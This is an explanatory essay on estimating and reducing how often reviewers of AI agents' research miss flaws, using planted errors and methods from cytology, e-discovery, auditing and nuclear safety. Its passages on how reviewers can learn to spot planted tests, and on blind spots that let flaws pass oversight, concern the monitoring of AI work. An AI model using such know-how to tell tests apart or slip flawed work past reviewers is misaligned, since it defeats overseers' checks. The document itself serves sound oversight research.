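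Mistakes that agents have made are a good source of realistic flaws to plant, but most of the known ones were caught by somebody. A collection of them will leave out the kinds that usually get past reviewers, so it will overstate reviewers' sensitivity. The organisers can reduce this bias by adding flaws that reviewers missed and someone found later, for example by rerunning an experiment. They can also make artificial flaws of kinds that reviewers rarely report, but then they have to guess how common these are in real work.

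### Grading errors by severity

Organisers can grade research errors by severity, though most can't be measured by length as cracks can. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) placed 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They used four types of error at three levels of severity. The table gives examples from the astrophysics papers.

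| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited figure changes from 14.3 to 16.5 percent | The paper presents an observational study as a simulation | The paper reverses a cited conclusion |
| Numbers | The abstract has 0.35 where the body has 0.34 | A 13-hour job, made 200 times faster, takes 6 minutes instead of 4 | The abstract has 140 galaxies instead of 14 |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | A product replaces a sum | A term has impossible units |
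| General | A typing error | The paper mentions checks that appear nowhere in it | The abstract contradicts the body |

Each paper had three altered copies, each containing one error of every type. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each severity. The exception was an astrophysics paper with too few equations for the mathematical errors. A fourth copy had no planted errors and was used to check for false alarms. A language model suggested each edit, and a program checked that the edit changed the text and that the paper still compiled.

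The twelve reviewers in the study were AI systems, so their scores don't measure how well people would do. Most found more errors as severity increased. The three strongest found between 57 and 73 percent of the subtle errors, while two small models trained on earlier reviews found almost no errors at any severity level. The type of error also mattered. The team's own system, Skepthical, found 80 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers but only 47 percent of the false citations.

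For most of the systems, fewer than 10 percent of the flags on the unaltered papers were clearly false. The false-alarm rate in the Rogan–Gladen correction is the share of sound papers that a reviewer flags, so this share of flags can't be used in its place. The unaltered papers may also contain real errors.

A developer would have to adapt these grades before using them in an audit, because they mainly reflect how easy an error should be to notice, not how much harm it does. A wrong sign in an equation, for example, may be subtle and still ruin a result. Zubeldia and colleagues also note that a "subtle" citation error is not necessarily as hard to find as a "subtle" mathematical one. Their benchmark leaves out missing controls and badly designed experiments, which are among the most important flaws in research.

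If the planted error is a contaminated test, the blatant version could be a training file that contains the whole test under its original name. In the clear version, 180 of the 500 problems could appear word for word under another name, and in the subtle version they could be reworded. Suppose reviewers examine 20 planted errors of each grade and find 18 of the blatant ones, 12 of the clear ones and 6 of the subtle ones. The last column applies to 600 clean items and uses the low end of each interval.

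| Severity | Found, of 20 | 95% interval for sensitivity | Highest flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 18 | 68–99% | 0.7% |
| Clear | 12 | 36–81% | 1.4% |
| Subtle | 6 | 12–54% | 4.2% |

The reviewers found 60 percent overall, as in the first example, but the clean audit sets a much weaker limit on subtle contamination than on blatant contamination.

### Keeping false results out of the research record

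A fake bomb projected onto a screener's display disappears after the screener responds, but a planted research result can spread. Another agent might choose its next experiment based on the result, a colleague might copy it into a presentation, or it could end up in a later model's training data. The risk is greatest for planted errors that reviewers miss, because results can normally be used once they are approved.

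The safest approach is to show the altered version only in the reviewers' software and keep the original in the shared codebase, much as Anthropic's test changed only the text of a permission prompt. But a reviewer who looks up the experiment in the shared codebase may see that the two versions differ and realise it is a test. The organisers can avoid this by making a separate copy of the whole project that only reviewers can open, although this takes more work.

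Someone outside the review team should keep a list of every planted error and the files it affects. The review software can withdraw each altered item as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, whether or not they caught the error. The organisers can then search the shared files for copies. They should plant only results they are sure they can remove.

### When reviewers learn to recognise the tests

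Reviewers may learn to spot planted errors by signs that real flaws lack. In AI research, the equivalent of the airport's reused bag might be a file with an unusual date or a sentence that doesn't match the agent's style. Reviewers who look for such signs will score well on the test without getting better at finding real flaws, and they may get worse if they search for signs of tampering instead of checking the experiment.

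Airport screeners learn immediately whether they have caught a projected threat, which helps them improve but also teaches them what projected threats look like. A developer could wait until the end of a review period to tell reviewers which errors it had planted, and then not reuse those errors with the same people. Reviewers would learn from their misses later, but the measurement would be more trustworthy.

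The developer can also test how well the planted errors are disguised. As in Houston, reviewers could report any item they suspect is a test, and the organisers could compare their sensitivity on suspected and unsuspected items. The organisers could also copy and edit some sound experiments in the same way, without adding a flaw. If reviewers flag these more often than other sound items, the process is leaving signs that reviewers notice.

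Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of flaw the organisers thought of, even when the errors are perfectly disguised. If the organisers had shared the DiscoveryAgent system's mistaken idea of a gene family, they would not have planted that error, and they could have approved an experiment containing it as a sound example.

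## How can misses be estimated when nobody knows the right answer?

To learn about flaws nobody thought to plant, a developer has to look for misses among real items, which have no answer key. Other fields have several ways to do this, and each depends on an assumption about the people checking.

### Reading the passed items again

In a Pap test, a laboratory worker searches a slide of cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or changes that can lead to it. Most slides are normal, and a missed abnormality can go unnoticed for years. US regulations (42 CFR 493.1274) therefore require laboratories to re-read at least 10 percent of the cases that their screeners judged negative. The laboratory must choose cases at random, include some women with a higher than average risk, and finish re-reading the cases before it reports their results.

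The same rule limits each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work, which leaves just under five minutes a slide. Laboratories must treat this as a maximum, not a target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, based partly on the re-read slides, and reassesses it at least every six months. An AI developer could likewise cap the number of reviews per day and lower the cap for reviewers who miss too much.

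But re-reading finds few of the misses. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed 25,124 slides from a trial of AutoPap, an automated slide reader. Counting even doubtful cells as abnormal, people who re-read slides first read as negative missed 73 percent of the abnormal ones, more than three times the miss rate of the original screening. They caught 11 cases, which lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1 percent. When AutoPap did the re-reading, it missed 34 percent and caught 80 cases.

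Re-readers may do this poorly because one trained person has already missed every abnormal slide they see, there are very few such slides, and they know that a colleague saw nothing wrong. A second reviewer of research actions that a first reviewer passed would be in the same position. Suppose a sample contains 20 flawed items and the reviewers flag 12 of them. A colleague then re-reads everything they passed and catches 27 percent of the eight remaining flaws, or about two. The developer now knows of 14 flaws and calculates a sensitivity of 12 out of 14, or 86 percent, when the true figure is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent.

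Cytology laboratories have overestimated their sensitivity for years. Most US laboratories that use re-reading report a sensitivity well above 95 percent, while large blinded studies consistently find about 80 percent, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009).

Some published miss rates also measure the wrong thing. *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found rates from less than 1 percent to 93 percent. Some of these were the share of negative slides that turned out to be abnormal, not the share of abnormal slides that screeners had passed as negative. In one study it covers, re-reading 19,474 negative slides showed that 2 percent were abnormal, but screeners had missed 30 percent of the abnormal slides. A developer who rechecks approved items and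 finds 98 percent of them sound could likewise have reviewers who miss 30 percent of the flawed items.

Renshaw and his co-authors recommend a quick look before the full examination instead of a second look after it. At a hospital laboratory in Montreal, screeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 slides and recorded a verdict. A different person then screened the slide fully without knowing that verdict. The laboratory can use the abnormal slides found in the full screening to estimate how many the quick readers miss, and correct for it. If the quick readers catch only half of the abnormal slides, an apparent miss rate of 6 percent for the full screening becomes 12 percent after correction. The corrected sensitivity of the full screening was 85 percent in the first eight months and 88 percent in the next eight, and individual screeners ranged from 64 to 100 percent.

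A 90-second look would work for crashed runs but not for a contaminated test, which takes an hour to uncover. Renshaw and colleagues also checked whether a laboratory could skip the extra reading and judge screeners by how many slides they flag. The flag rate tracked sensitivity closely among 11 screeners whose overall sensitivity was 85 percent (a correlation of 0.83), but was uncorrelated with it among 11 whose overall sensitivity was 95 percent. So a low flag rate may help identify weak reviewers in a team that is doing badly, but is little help in a good team.

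### Sampling the documents that nobody opened

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and there can be millions to search. Software ranks the documents, and people read only the ones it ranks highest. Lawyers then often run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the remaining documents and count the relevant ones. They use the result to estimate recall (also called sensitivity), the share of all relevant documents that the process found.

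*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example with five million documents.

| | Read and judged relevant | Read and judged irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

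An elusion test samples only the last column and treats every reviewer decision as correct, which gives a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76 percent. Sampling all three columns gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37 percent. Reviewers had read and rejected most of the relevant documents that were missed.

ACEDS describes a real regulatory case in which an elusion test found no relevant documents, which gave a recall of 100 percent. When an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier verdicts, recall was 64 percent. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, works for a company that provides such services and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But courts in two large cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, have taken the same view and ordered samples from all three groups.

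Lawyers don't always mean the same thing by "elusion test". The law firm Sidley summarises a decision in which the sample, typically 1,000 to 2,400 documents, also included documents that reviewers had read and rejected. An AI developer may also discard transcripts at several stages. Automated monitors might flag some transcripts, a later stage might drop most of the flags, and people might pass most of what remains. A flaw can be missed at any of these stages, and a sample of only the unflagged transcripts would leave out flaws in transcripts that people had read and passed.

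The expert who checks the sample can also be wrong. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) reports that, in the same regulatory case, the first reviewers had rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the reviewers considered relevant. Experts are also inconsistent over time. In published comparisons of one expert's judgements at different times, 60 to 81 percent of the documents the expert ever called relevant got that verdict both times. The 64 percent therefore measures agreement with one expert, and the reviewers may have been right about some of the "misses".

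Checkers must not know the earlier verdicts. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that if checkers know or can guess how someone previously coded a document, there is no limit to how wrong the estimate can be. A developer who asks a colleague to recheck "the items we approved" reveals the verdict. Mixing passed and flagged items in one batch would hide the verdict.

Lawyers exaggerate the precision of these samples, according to the same paper. A sample of 2,400 documents can estimate a share of the whole collection with a margin of error of two percentage points. But if 1 percent of the collection is relevant, the sample contains only about 24 relevant documents from which to estimate recall, and the margin is closer to 20 points.

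Asking reviewers how thorough they were is not a reliable way to estimate misses. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20 percent.

### Inspecting the riskiest files

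Government inspectors of accounting firms also re-examine finished work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board selects some of each firm's audits, reads parts of the files and judges whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. It picks most audits because the company or the audit looks risky, and adds some at random. This is a sensible way to find bad audits, but the share of inspected audits with a problem is a poor guide to the share among all audits.

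Suppose 400 of 4,000 audits are risky, and 40 percent of those are deficient, compared with 5 percent of the others. The true deficiency rate across all 4,000 is 8.5 percent. Inspectors who open 80 risky files and 20 others will find about 33 deficient ones, or 33 percent. They can recover the 8.5 percent by weighting each group by its share of all audits, but the result depends heavily on the one deficient file among the 20.

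An AI developer has the same problem if its staff read the transcripts that monitors rank as most worrying. It can solve it the same way, by adding a random group of transcripts with a known chance of selection. Inspectors also read the auditors' records rather than repeating the audit, so they can see that nobody tested an invoice but usually won't learn whether it was false.

### Two reviewers who do not confer

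Biologists estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many in a second catch are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Software engineers use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects their inspectors have missed.

Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, examine the same items separately. Ana finds 20 flaws, Ben finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists. If Ben is as likely to find a flaw that Ana found as any other flaw, then his share of Ana's flaws equals his share of all *N* flaws:

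10 / 20 = 15 / *N*, so *N* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they have found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves five that both missed. The overlap also gives each person's sensitivity: Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, or 50 percent, and Ana found 10 of Ben's 15, or 67 percent. With counts this small, the estimate is rough. A 95 percent interval for the total runs from 25 to about 36, so the pair may have missed anywhere from zero to about 11 flaws.

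*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea's use in software testing to Mills, who proposed in 1972 adding artificial defects to a program and seeing what share of them the testers found. Critics replied that artificial defects were much easier to find than real ones. A year later, Basin replaced the artificial defects with a second tester, whose finds could be compared with the first tester's. Eick and colleagues brought the method to software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Eick's team had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

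The calculation goes wrong when the same flaws are easy or hard for both reviewers. In the next example, each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 20 easy flaws and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. The counts are averages.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by Ana | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by Ben | 18 | 2 | 20 |
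| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 20 | 20 | 24.4 |

Because the reviewers' lists are nearly identical, the formula gives an estimate of about one missed flaw, but they missed more than 16. If neither reviewer thinks to compare training data with test data, the estimate will be the same no matter how many contaminated tests the items contain.

The formula gives the right answer for each kind of flaw separately, so grouping flaws by difficulty should help. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried a similar correction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, because the unmet assumptions led to estimates that were too low. They grouped faults by how many inspectors had found them. In a test on a document with spelling and grammar mistakes, one version of the correction still gave a total that was too low, and another gave one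 that was too high. Hard flaws also produce too little overlap. With an average of 0.2 in common, Ana and Ben would usually share none, and the formula would divide by zero.

Briand and colleagues tested the method using records from NASA software professionals, who had each inspected a requirements document with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors from these records and compared six versions of the estimate with the true count. Most estimates were too low. With two or three inspectors, no version was satisfactory, because each was typically off by more than 20 percent or occasionally far too high. The most usable version for three inspectors was typically 27 percent too low.

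One recommended method for four or more inspectors is the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different defects found by *k* inspectors and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one inspector found. If four inspectors find 25 different defects, and eight of them were each found by only one inspector, the estimated total is 25 + 8 × 3/4, or 31.

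An audit of AI research would be harder than these inspections. If 600 items contain three flaws and two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 50 percent, the chance that they find no flaw in common is 42 percent. The estimate can also be too high. If Ana checks only code and Ben checks only data, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough they are. False alarms also inflate the estimate because most appear on only one list, so someone has to confirm the flags first. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded comments describe the same flaw.

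### Models without a reference answer

Capture–recapture needs confirmed flaws, but sometimes nobody can be sure whether a flag is right. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* gives an early example, using results from the Christie Hospital in Manchester, which retested a sample of women three months after a negative smear. The first estimate of the miss rate ignored the possibility that some positive retests were wrong. Two statistical models avoid this by treating the true answer as unknown and estimating each reviewer's rates of both misses and false alarms.

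In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method for estimating the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who has the disease. Both tests are applied to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. In an audit, two reviewers would replace the tests, and two pools of research actions could replace the populations. Here are invented verdicts from two reviewers, Ana and Ben, on 1,000 items from each pool.

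| | Both flag | Only Ana flags | Only Ben flags | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 49 | 121 | 91 | 739 |
| Pool 2 | 166 | 214 | 94 | 526 |

The six unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each reviewer and a flaw rate for each pool. Each row has four counts that add up to 1,000, so only three are independent, and the two rows together supply six, just enough to solve for the unknowns. The solution is a sensitivity of 80 percent for Ana and 50 percent for Ben, a specificity of 90 percent for both, and flaw rates of 10 and 40 percent. Swapping "flawed" and "sound" gives a second solution that fits equally well, but it would mean that both reviewers do worse than chance.

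The model assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent given an item's true state. Among flawed items, Ben is no more likely to miss the ones Ana misses than the ones she catches. Suppose that 200 of the apparently sound items in pool 1 were contaminated tests, and that neither reviewer flagged these more often than sound work. Every count in the table would stay the same, and the model would still estimate a flaw rate of 10 percent, although the true rate would be 30 percent. The model needs all six numbers to estimate its six unknowns, so none remain to test the assumption.

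Hui and Walter also assumed that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Human reviewers' error rates may differ between the two, because people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. A developer can reduce this problem by mixing both pools in one queue, so that reviewers don't face a run of items from the cleaner pool. Mixing doesn't correct for differences in the kinds of flaws, which may arise when the pools come from different agents.

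Philip Dawid and Allan Skene (1979) developed a method for cases where several doctors record their views of the same patients. Applied to reviewers, it starts from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates how often each reviewer departs from those answers, and recalculates the probability that each item is flawed, giving more weight to the more reliable reviewers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. For yes-or-no verdicts, three reviewers and a single pool of items are enough, since there are seven unknowns and seven independent counts.

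The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose the method estimates that 10 percent of items are flawed, that Ana has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, and that Ben and a third reviewer, Chloe, each have a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. If only Ana flags an item, the relative weight for "flawed" is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225 and for "sound" it is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0146, so the probability that the item is flawed is 61 percent. If Ben and Chloe flag an item that Ana passes, the probability is only 22 percent.

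This method also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and it can do more damage here when that assumption is false. If Ben and Chloe learned the job together and make the same mistakes, they will often outvote Ana. The method may then rate Ana as the unreliable one and give her correct verdicts less weight.

### Waiting for flaws to surface

Some misses are discovered later. Cancer-screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next scheduled test. A Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography used the same measure. *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* reports that 1,460 women in Poland developed invasive cervical cancer within three years of their last smear in the national programme. For 399 of them, or 27 percent, that smear had been judged normal.

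*Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* reports a review of 61 negative smears from 41 women who later had cervical cancer, along with 122 from women who did not. Of the cancer patients' smears that were good enough to judge, 27 percent proved abnormal on review, while none of the other women's smears did. The rest of the cancer patients' usable smears still looked normal to an expert. A cancer may have grown after the test, or the doctor may have failed to collect any abnormal cells. The result therefore doesn't mean that the laboratories missed 27 percent of detectable cancers.

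Reviewers who know that a patient later developed cancer may see warning signs that nobody could have been expected to notice. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a Polish audit that guarded against this by mixing two other slides with each one that had preceded a cancer. Three pathologists, each with 30 years of experience, read the whole set independently, and at least two had to agree. The US cytology rule requires a simpler review. When a patient has a serious abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine all the negative slides it still has from her tests in the past five years.

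For AI research, Chan and colleagues proposed a similar measure in March 2026, which they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A developer would randomly sample agents' work, such as code changes, data analyses and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each sample, it would record the kind of human review, how much AI systems helped with the review, and any defects found. It would also record each defect's severity and whether someone found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. The developer could then compare defect rates between levels of oversight.

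If reviewers catch 60 defects in a batch of code changes and 20 more turn up over the next six months, their apparent sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent. If another 20 defects never turn up, their true sensitivity is 60 percent. This estimate will nearly always be too high, especially for work that nobody uses again. A bug in production code may crash something within days, but a false claim in an internal write-up can go unnoticed for years. The contaminated test in the invented audit might be discovered only if the filtered model did worse than people expected on new problems and somebody asked why.

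Comparisons between levels of oversight can mislead too. A developer will probably review its riskiest changes most closely, and those may still produce more defects later than trivial changes that nobody read. Assigning the level of review at random, at least where a mistake would do little harm, would remove this problem. The developer should also allow every item the same amount of time for defects to appear, or recent work will look better than old work.

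Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take the most effort of all the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Developers would have to trace which parts of a piece of work came from an agent and agree on what counts as a defect. Defining defects is fairly straightforward for code, but researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a paper is defective. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make agents' work look cleaner than it is.

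### Cost, delay and bias

The costs below are for a sample of 600 items that take ten minutes each, or 100 hours for one reviewer.

| Method | Extra cost | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading a tenth of the passed items | About 10 hours | Days | Sensitivity looks too high because the re-reader also misses flaws |
| Sampling every discard pile | 10 minutes for each sampled item, and an expert's time | Days or weeks | The expert's errors count as the reviewers' errors, or hide them |
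| Inspecting risky files | Depends on the number of files | Months | The flaw rate looks too high unless the groups are weighted |
| Capture–recapture | 100 hours for each extra reviewer | Days | Too few misses when reviewers share blind spots |
| Hui–Walter | 100 hours for a second reviewer, and a second pool | Days | Flaws that both reviewers overlook count as sound items |
| Dawid–Skene | 200 hours for two more reviewers | Days | The same, and reviewers who err together gain too much weight |
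| Later discovery | Little reviewing, but a lasting system of records | Months or years | Flaws that never surface do not count |

A developer can't test the assumption of independent errors by comparing these estimates, because a blind spot shared by the whole staff lowers the number of known misses in nearly all of them. Planted errors can provide a partial test. Two reviewers who each miss 20 of the same 50 planted errors should have about eight misses in common if their errors are independent. If they have 15 in common, the capture–recapture estimate for their real items is probably too low.

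## What lowers the miss rate, and by how much?

The most obvious way to catch what one reviewer misses is to add a second reviewer. If each misses 10 percent of flaws, and their misses are unrelated, the two together will miss only 1 percent. But a second reviewer helps much less if both have the same blind spots, because they will miss the same flaws.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Engineers who study accident risks at nuclear power plants have long needed a number for this, because operators there routinely check each other's work. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann proposed one in NUREG/CR-1278, a handbook on human error that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued as a draft in October 1980.

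Their model has five levels of dependence. At zero dependence, the first checker's failure makes no difference to the second. At complete dependence, the second checker always fails when the first has failed. Suppose the second checker normally misses a share *k* of errors. Among the errors that the first checker missed, the second misses a larger share:

*a* + (1 − *a*)·*k*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence. The table shows the result when each checker misses 10 percent of errors.

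| Level of dependence | *a* | Second checker misses an error that the first missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Swain and Guttmann expected dependence to rise when two checks are close together in time or place and when the checkers have similar training, status and responsibilities. For routine work, they recommend assuming high dependence between one checker and the next and giving no credit for more than two. Later checkers do not expect to find anything and may regard the task as make-work.

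They illustrate the levels with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures twice in the same direction will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes the two attempts less dependent, and waiting a day makes them essentially independent. Waiting does not help with an ambiguous instruction on the form, because the person will probably read it the same way again. The contaminated test in the invented audit is more like the ambiguous instruction. A reviewer who does not think of comparing the training file with the test problems today is unlikely to think of it tomorrow, and a colleague trained in the same team may not think of it either.

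The values of *a* are guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gives no documented basis for them and itself recommends revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated *a* from student operators on a reactor simulator and got values from 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate is based on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the same person performed both, so the results are weak evidence for cases where two people perform them. In a newer NRC method, analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, then use those circumstances to recalculate its chance of failure.

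The handbook describes one experiment in which experienced staff at an electronics plant inspected the same products in turn. The first inspection found 45 percent of the defects, and the next two each added about 15 percentage points, bringing the total to 75 percent. Three independent inspections that each caught 45 percent would have found 83 percent. Inspectors found essentially nothing new after the sixth inspection. Swain and Guttmann expected checkers to do less well in ordinary work, because these inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge.

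A developer can measure *a* instead of guessing it. The two reviewers who each missed 20 of 50 planted errors had 15 misses in common. The second reviewer missed 75 percent of the errors the first missed, compared with 40 percent overall, so *a* is (0.75 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.58. This is slightly worse than the high-dependence case.

A second reviewer, even an independent one, is often more useful reading items the first has not read. Suppose one reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.5 examines 600 items, so that *n*·*s* is 300. If a colleague with the same sensitivity reads the same 600, *n*·*s* rises to 375 under high dependence or 450 under independence. If the colleague reads 600 new items, it rises to 600. When both reviewers are equally good at catching the same kinds of flaws, reading new items is always better for setting an upper limit on the flaw rate of a large pool.

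A second reading is worth the extra reviewer time when each individual item matters, as with code about to enter a shared codebase, or when the pool is too small to supply new items. It also helps when the second reviewer can catch kinds of flaws that the first always misses.

### Double checks that are not independent

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses followed such rules more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

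*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second check of medication "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and colleagues to do it properly, and some thought it pointless for familiar drugs and patients. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

Staff may skip most of a double check even when there are errors to find. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants worked through a simulated drug round with planted hazards, such as expired drugs and a documented allergy. They spotted or avoided a median of six of eight hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. Fewer than half checked the dose.

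Swain and Guttmann saw the same thing in a factory. An inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a bolt should be fastened and then watch the meter on the assembler's wrench. Instead, he asked the assembler for the correct value. The assembler tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and stopped when the inspector said "OK". An analyst reading the written procedure would have assumed that the inspector caught 90 percent of errors, but in practice nobody was checking the assembler's work.

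*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double-checking to a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses, although wards that double-check may differ in other ways. The same article cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most studies in that review did not establish whether the checks were independent, so the review does not settle whether independent checks would reduce errors.

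In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors more effectively than units that double-checked every drug. This could mean nurses check more carefully when they do it less often. But the survey counts reported errors, and some units may report more of their errors than others.

Radiologists have more experience with separate second readings. Geijer and Geijer (2018) reviewed the research in *Added Value of Double Reading in Diagnostic Radiology* and generally found low rates of disagreement between the two readers. They suggest reserving systematic double reading for high-risk examinations, and found signs that a subspecialist improves the reports. This supports choosing a second reviewer for different expertise rather than simply adding another reviewer.

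A second person may not help at all when both people trust the same machine. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on tasks with an automated aid. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong advice. Two reviewers who both start from the agent's write-up are in much the same position. A more independent second review would start from the research question and the trace, and the reviewers would compare notes only after both had recorded a verdict.

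### Breaks, feedback and accountability

Norman Mackworth found that breaks restored attention in his clock-watching experiments, but in an audit they may lose as many catches as they gain, because they take up reviewing time. If reviewers' catches declined as fast as the food-safety inspectors' citations, by 3.73 percent an hour, reviewers would catch about 7 percent fewer errors over a four-hour session than if they stayed fresh throughout. Breaks could recover at most that 7 percent, and five minutes off in every hour would use up 8 percent of the reviewing time. Rotating reviewers to other duties they have to do anyway avoids losing that time. A telephone call also restored attention in Mackworth's experiments, which suggests that a change of activity may be enough.

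The evidence on feedback is mixed. Feedback helped Mackworth's participants, but *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that showing people where they had looked did not make them better at finding targets. For a reviewer of AI research, useful feedback would probably describe each planted error they missed and the step that would have revealed it. This could correct gaps in knowledge as well as lapses of attention, but its effect on this kind of review is unknown.

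Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid than students who did not. Holding reviewers accountable for the number of items they clear would not have the same benefit.

Accountability may be hard to impose on professionals. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that telling airline pilots they would be held accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Holding reviewers accountable also requires a way to detect their misses, which planted errors provide.

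### Making the check harder to skip

In the NRC handbook, a checker's miss rate depends most on the type of check. Swain and Guttmann estimate that checkers miss 20 percent of errors when working without written materials, 10 percent with a checklist or written procedure, and 1 percent when the check involves measurement or other hands-on work. They extrapolated these figures from factory inspection and their experience in weapons production, and assumed that anyone who looks at the error can recognise it. The figures can't be used to estimate how often reviewers would miss a flaw in an experiment, but the tenfold difference between checking with a written procedure and checking by measurement is plausible.

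For the contaminated test, a hands-on check could be a program that compares the training file with the test problems. The review software could block a verdict until the reviewer had run the program and recorded the overlap. This would work even if the reviewer was tired, rushed or had never heard of contamination. But the program would catch only copied or lightly edited problems, and this approach wouldn't help with flaws that nobody had written a program to detect.

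A paper checklist is easier to evade. Swain and Guttmann assume that half of users tick off several items at once, and some commenters on the draft thought even that was optimistic. At one plant, technicians only glanced at written procedures even though managers threatened to dock the pay of anyone who ignored them. The problem eased after someone cut the excess words from the procedures.

Another way to change the task is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In their experiment with 199 people, the designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing its answer and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so reviewers might look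 for ways around them.

In the heart-sound study, by contrast, answering first did not help doctors once the AI began to fail. But those doctors could do little to settle a disagreement except listen again, whereas a research reviewer can often run a test. Before reading the write-up, reviewers may therefore do better to list what could make a claimed gain false than to guess whether the claim is true. The list would give them things to check, but this too is untested.

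### AI as a second reader

The strongest trial of any remedy comes from breast screening in Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other, an AI system scored the mammograms, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists missed 19.5 percent of cancers at screening with AI and 26.2 percent without it, a reduction of about a quarter, and raised no more false alarms with AI.

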